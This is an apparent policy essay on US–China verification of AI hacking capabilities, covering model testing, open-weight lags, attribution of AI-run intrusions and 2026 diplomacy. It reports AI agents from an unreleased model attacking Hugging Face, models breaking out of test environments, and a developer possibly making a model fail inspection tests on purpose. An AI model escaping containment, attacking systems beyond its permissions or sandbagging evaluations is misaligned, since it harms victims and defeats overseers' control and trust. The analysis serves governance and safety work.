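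Some outside testing is now routine. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, launched to track models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cyber offence is one of the four subjects it covers. Repeated tests of this kind would show a trend.

Western governments test Chinese models too, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Their task is easier because many leading Chinese models have open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that ordinary tests, which only send a model requests and read its answers, give a lower bound on the worst it can do. Testers with the weights can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and get much closer to the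 upper bound.

American officials could measure what GLM 5.3 can do without safeguards, at whatever budget they liked. Chinese testers have to work with American models that refuse requests, and Washington can restrict even that access, as its licence rule did in June 2026. A treaty that relied only on outside tests would expose China's models far more than America's, so China would have good reason to ask for access in return.

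### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outside laboratories can test a model only after its release. The Shanghai laboratory tested a version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025 and published its results 66 days later. Astra's release began 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. At the same speed, a foreign laboratory would have reported on Astra around 8 November, three months after the warning. By then OpenAI had been training future versions of the model for ten weeks, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra that same month.

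The report would also have covered a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful hacking requests. Britain's AISI got a pre-release version with the cyber filters switched off, but AISI works for a friendly government. A rival state could know only what OpenAI and AISI chose to publish.

In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so no outside test could have covered it. The public learned that OpenAI was responsible because the company disclosed it. CNA reports that AI companies then revealed other breakouts, some only after independent researchers had discovered them.

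Sensible safety rules make this problem worse, because the closer a model is to a halt threshold, the less a rival will be able to test it. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer suspends the release of an open-weight model that crosses a red line. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as downloadable weights. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

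### Whether investigators can recognise an AI-run attack

Hugging Face recognised within days that its attackers were AI agents, but did not name their developer. A victim can therefore sometimes recognise an AI-run attack fairly quickly, but may need the developer's help to find out whose model it was, and a secret government laboratory would have no reason to help.

Investigators can look for signs that an AI agent ran an intrusion. Agents may act several times a second, pursue many targets at once, try invented passwords, set off decoy servers, or write code full of textbook explanations. These signs are unreliable because ordinary scanning programs also work at machine speed, a person can imitate an AI's style, and a careful operator can make agents work slowly. Researchers do not appear to have published a forensic method shown to reliably distinguish AI-run intrusions from human ones.

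Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 serious intrusions are AI-run, and that 45 of these show machine speed and constant activity. If a tenth of the 950 human-run intrusions look the same because the attackers use scripts, 95 human-run intrusions would also show these signs. An intrusion with these signs would then have only about a one-in-three chance of being AI-run. A fairly good clue could therefore mislead a government while AI-run attacks are rare.

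The company whose model the attackers used often has the best evidence. Anthropic estimated AI's share of the GTG-1002 campaign from requests to its own service, which the victims could not see. Developers of open-weight models have no such records and, as Tse and colleagues note, cannot trace misuse to its source. Researchers are trying to build identifying marks into models, but these are harder to preserve once anyone can modify the weights.

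Even a confirmed AI-run intrusion would not show that the attackers' country had crossed the threshold. The attackers might have used another country's model, as the Chinese group did with Claude.

### The outages of November 2026

A government may also suspect an attack when none has occurred. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that many people connected the failures to social media posts that had warned of a global cyberattack on the 17th.

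Officials have not found that a cyberattack or AI caused the recent tech outages. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told House lawmakers that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes. Microsoft blamed a software defect dating from July, combined with rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity, and said it had found no evidence of an attack or AI interference. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the NSA routine maintenance.

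The aviation failure was the most disruptive. IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026) reports that it affected 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres and stopped departures for about four hours and 45 minutes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said excessive data had flooded its network, possibly from a site where a contractor was replacing equipment. The agency had found no indication of an attack but was still investigating the root cause.

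Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI may have played an indirect role in the recent outages. He said that AI was finding vulnerabilities so quickly that organisations were rushing to install fixes, which might strain their systems. He called this assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that neither the FAA nor the NSA had established this strain as a shared cause. If he is right, AI contributed by helping defenders, and the outages are not evidence of an autonomous attack.

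Herbert Lin of Stanford University said in the L.A. Times article *'It's not fine'* (2026) that a common agent behind the failures seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. A treaty that let a government demand a halt on suspicion would be most dangerous during such a week, when the public is frightened and investigators have only partial answers. The treaty should first require a confirmed intrusion and evidence that both sides can examine.

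### Checks that need some access

The easiest check is a shared test suite, such as AgentCyberRange, that each developer runs on its own models. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure, which would let auditors compare companies and leave any company free to adopt stricter rules. They think this is feasible at OpenAI's High level, which resembles Google DeepMind's threshold, but unachievable for now at OpenAI's Critical level, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent. A halt threshold would probably be near Critical, so states would have to write their own standard.

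A shared test suite reveals few secrets, but each developer still tests itself, so joint testing would make cheating harder. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group with a co-lead from Cambridge, recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing models together, and later explore accepting each other's results. It proposes reviewing developers' records, testing how models behave, and eventually adding technical checks such as hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running. Fithian says the tools for verifying what chips are doing are unfinished.

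The conference's support for joint testing is encouraging because its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. But the document does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military uses of AI. Intelligence services and armed forces would be the hardest to inspect.

Outside evaluators working inside companies could see much more, as METR and Redwood Research did after the attack on Hugging Face. But China would have little reason to trust American evaluators chosen by OpenAI, and the United States would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into OpenAI. Both might accept evaluators from a third country, but those evaluators would still learn trade secrets and could become targets for spies.

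Incident notification is mainly useful for autonomous attacks. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, but many countries lack the procedures that would make such a channel work. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The conference suggests using the same basic fields in all reports, such as the systems involved and the severity of the harm.

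A notification would reveal which networks attackers had breached, and a country whose model was responsible would be admitting that it had crossed the threshold. Companies also fear liability, and CNA reports that the American law protecting firms that share threat information was due to expire in December 2026.

### The level that is easiest to check

States could easily test whether released models help novices hack, but public agents have probably reached that level already, so the test would not help states decide when to halt. Autonomous attack is the hardest level to check because a proper test needs a defended network, and the evidence left by real intrusions is too ambiguous to substitute for one.

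Expert-level exploitation is easier to check because both governments can run the same exploit and see whether it works. Inspectors could send the developer serious flaws that browser and operating-system makers had recently fixed. The developer would run its unreleased model on them with the filters off and a fixed amount of computing, then return the exploits while keeping the weights in-house. During a training run of four to six months, inspectors could repeat the test each month and might see the model's ability rising before training ended.

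This procedure can prove that a model has crossed the threshold, but cannot by itself prove that it has not, because a developer could submit a weaker model or tell the model to fail. Inspectors would need to match each large training run to a declared model, using records of chips and computing power. They could also test the model again after release and penalise a developer whose public version did much better than the submitted one. Retesting works well for open-weight models but poorly for closed ones, which might refuse the test tasks and so hide the difference.

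The developer would have to reveal that an unreleased model exists and roughly how well it can hack. It would also hand over working exploits for flaws that many users had not yet patched, so inspectors would have to guard them. Neither government would need to reveal its secret zero-days or how well its networks are defended. But neither could keep the other unsure about the abilities of its newest model, and intelligence services might find losing that advantage unacceptable.

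## Whether rival powers share an interest in a cyber threshold

Rival governments would accept inspections of their newest models only if they expected a halt to benefit them. The main argument that they would benefit is that a halt would limit the spread of advanced hacking ability. The United States and China already have elite hackers, so an AI model that matches an elite team adds less to their power than to a small state's or a ransomware gang's. Both also have banks, power grids and companies worth attacking, so both lose if the ability becomes common. This is a good reason to limit who gets a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to stop training one.

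NotPetya is a precedent for this kind of loss, since it used a leaked American exploit and its victims included American companies.

### How far open-weight models trail

One way to measure how quickly AI capabilities spread is to count the months between the release of a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

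In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
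| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

Overall, AISI estimates that the two models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the leader can. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

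Other estimates are similar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests models, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was released in August. Estimates of how far behind it is range from about four months, according to the US government, to six or seven months, which Epoch AI's Barry calculates from a combined index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

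AISI warned that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they repeated it 4 to 7 months later, the ability to write exploits for hardened software would become freely available between August and November 2026.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Results for the next open-weight model tested suggested that the jump would take longer. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

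Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind by that measure. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. With only ten attempts, its true success rate is very uncertain.

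Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. According to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. It failed to run its own code through any of the test's 41 flaws, while the top American models did so for 20 on average.

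The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from them. A criminal who can only use a stronger American model with its safeguards on might find Kimi K3 more useful. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the model's weights.

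The gap in exploit writing narrowed within weeks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes researchers using GLM-5.3 to find several unknown browser flaws and combine them into an exploit that could read a visitor's files. A smaller version built an exploit from two published flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and sells the restricted alternative. But CAISI, which does not sell models, also rates GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

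Open-weight models are further behind at running whole attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, while Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to hacking knowledge than to reliability over long operations.

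For simpler flaws, there may be no gap. In November the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run, more than any of the five closed models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that these costs leave out parts of the system, and the test did not include Anthropic's models.

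### Why a great power might prefer to continue

Great powers seem to think AI adds substantially to what they can already do, whereas the argument from spread assumes it adds little. The state-sponsored Chinese group behind GTG-1002 presumably had skilled hackers, yet it built its campaign around an American model. An intelligence service has a limited number of experts, and AI lets each of them handle more targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* similarly predicts that the cost of each additional sophisticated intrusion attempt will fall quickly.

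Some governments also benefit from hackers outside their own agencies. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with breaking into foreign networks, sometimes on orders from China's security ministries and sometimes on their own initiative, hoping to sell the ministries the data. A government with contractors like these may welcome better tools in private hands as long as the victims are abroad. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that AI agents running on private computers could transform both criminal and "quasi-state" campaigns, because they would help with many tasks at once. But nobody can restrict a downloaded model to foreign victims, so a government that tolerates such groups would also face attacks on its own companies.

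The leading country has another reason to continue. In September Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead of China. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne.

How much the lead is worth depends on how long it lasts. As a rough illustration, continuing benefits the leader if:

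**monthly value of the lead × months of lead > monthly cost of attacks after spread × months needed to repair defences**

Suppose a hacking ability is worth $2 billion a month to the leader while no one else has it, and that once it spreads, attacks cost the leader $1 billion a month for the 18 months it takes to repair defences. With a 12-month lead, the benefit is $24 billion and the cost is $18 billion, so the leader should continue. With a lead of five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, the benefit falls to $11 billion, and the leader would do better to prevent the spread. The break-even lead is nine months.

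The dollar figures are invented, but America's lead over China matters whatever they are. Trump's estimate of that lead is about twice what cyber tests suggest. He was talking about AI in general, though, and American companies also have unreleased models that lengthen the real lead. China may have unreleased models too.

### Who would be ahead when training stopped

A halt would also preserve any lead a country had when the halt began. Under a treaty that stopped training everywhere as soon as any model crossed the threshold, an American model would probably cross first. China would have little reason to sign, because the United States would have an ability that China lacked for as long as the halt lasted.

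If the treaty instead stopped each country only when its own models crossed the threshold, American companies would have to wait while Chinese ones caught up, which might take about half a year. Washington would have little reason to sign that version. The two governments would most easily agree on a level that neither has reached and neither is confident of reaching first. After Astra, this probably rules out expert-level exploitation.

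A limit on release avoids much of this problem because each country can keep its best models for itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 worked in a similar way. The states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to pass them to others, while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building their own.

### Open weights as Chinese policy

A limit on release would hurt China more, because its companies compete by giving their models away. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang committed China to open-source development and to sharing its expertise with poorer countries, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies. A rule that restricted the best hacking models to a few trusted users would closely resemble what he warned against.

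The United States limited access alone in June 2026, when its licence rule led Anthropic to switch off its Fable and Mythos models. The shutdown created an opening for China's GLM-5.2, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). Governments without a frontier developer have a further reason to oppose limits on open weights, because they could lose access to foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models as one protection against this, and notes that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

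Chinese developers do not always release models immediately. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote one view that the precautions showed that Chinese risk management for open-weight models was becoming more sophisticated. They also report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

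At the current rate of repair, maintainers would need more than two weeks, and more than the 4 to 7 months that AISI describes as preparation time for defenders, to clear the backlog of flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of their May meeting in Beijing and their September meeting in Washington. The specific AI commitments appear to date from September, when the governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November.

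The September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leader doesn't "open it up". He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

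In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Common testing methods are the item on this agenda closest to what a cyber threshold would need, but exchanging methods does not require either country to share its results or act on them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent also did not say whether the incident channel was working.

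The missing definition of an incident matters especially for hacking. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

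Days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. At the meeting on 19 November the leaders reached an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described on American television the next day. He gave a broad version, that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and a narrower one, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The narrower version might not cover hacking, since it is unclear whether a break-in by an intelligence service is a major military operation.

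Chinese accounts were more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep AI under human control. In its official summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

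The published accounts of these meetings describe no limits on training, including any level of hacking ability at which either country would stop. The understanding on military decisions concerns who orders an attack, so a country could honour it while training a model that can carry out the whole attack by itself. Even GTG-1002 might be consistent with it, since people approved the main steps.

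At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, with tariffs as their main unfinished business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If so, a shrinking lead might make Trump less open to an agreement even as it strengthened the case for one.

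### Halting training or limiting release at each level

Both countries suffer from ordinary cybercrime, but their shared interest in preventing it no longer gives them a reason to halt training when AI can help novices hack, because novices can already download models like Kimi K3. A rule restricting model releases could still keep better models from them.

The argument that rival powers share an interest in preventing the spread of hacking ability is strongest for expert-level vulnerability discovery, because a supply of zero-day exploits would give a gang or small state what only wealthy intelligence services could previously afford. But those services want the exploits too, so the shared interest is in denying them to others. This supports a common rule on releasing models. For example, developers could withhold the weights of any model that writes exploits for hardened software until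 the software's makers had used the model to find and fix the flaws.

China would give up more under such a rule, so it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to Mythos for Chinese defenders. Trump's refusal to "open it up" suggests he would resist. The rule would also have to come soon, since GLM-5.3's weights are already public.

A halt would add protection against stolen or leaked models, but it would have to cover much more than large new training runs. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai improved the model's hacking ability by training it further on practice cyber tasks, and a treaty that counted only new base models would have allowed that training.

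**Autonomous attack.** The best reason for a joint halt at this level is the danger of losing control of a model, which limiting its release does not address. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. If agents like these got into a Chinese power company, China might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and the United States could make the same mistake about Chinese agents. Either mistake would hurt both countries, whichever was ahead. Their governments have agreed to discuss incidents and human control, which are closer to this danger than to the spread of hacking tools.

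Better containment would reduce the same danger with much less sacrifice than a halt, and both governments would probably try it first. They might agree to stop training a model that had broken out of its test environment until they understood why, as OpenAI did on its own in September. Halting all frontier training because a model *could* carry out such an attack would also require them to give up a weapon that both probably want, and nothing they said in 2026 suggests they are ready to do that.
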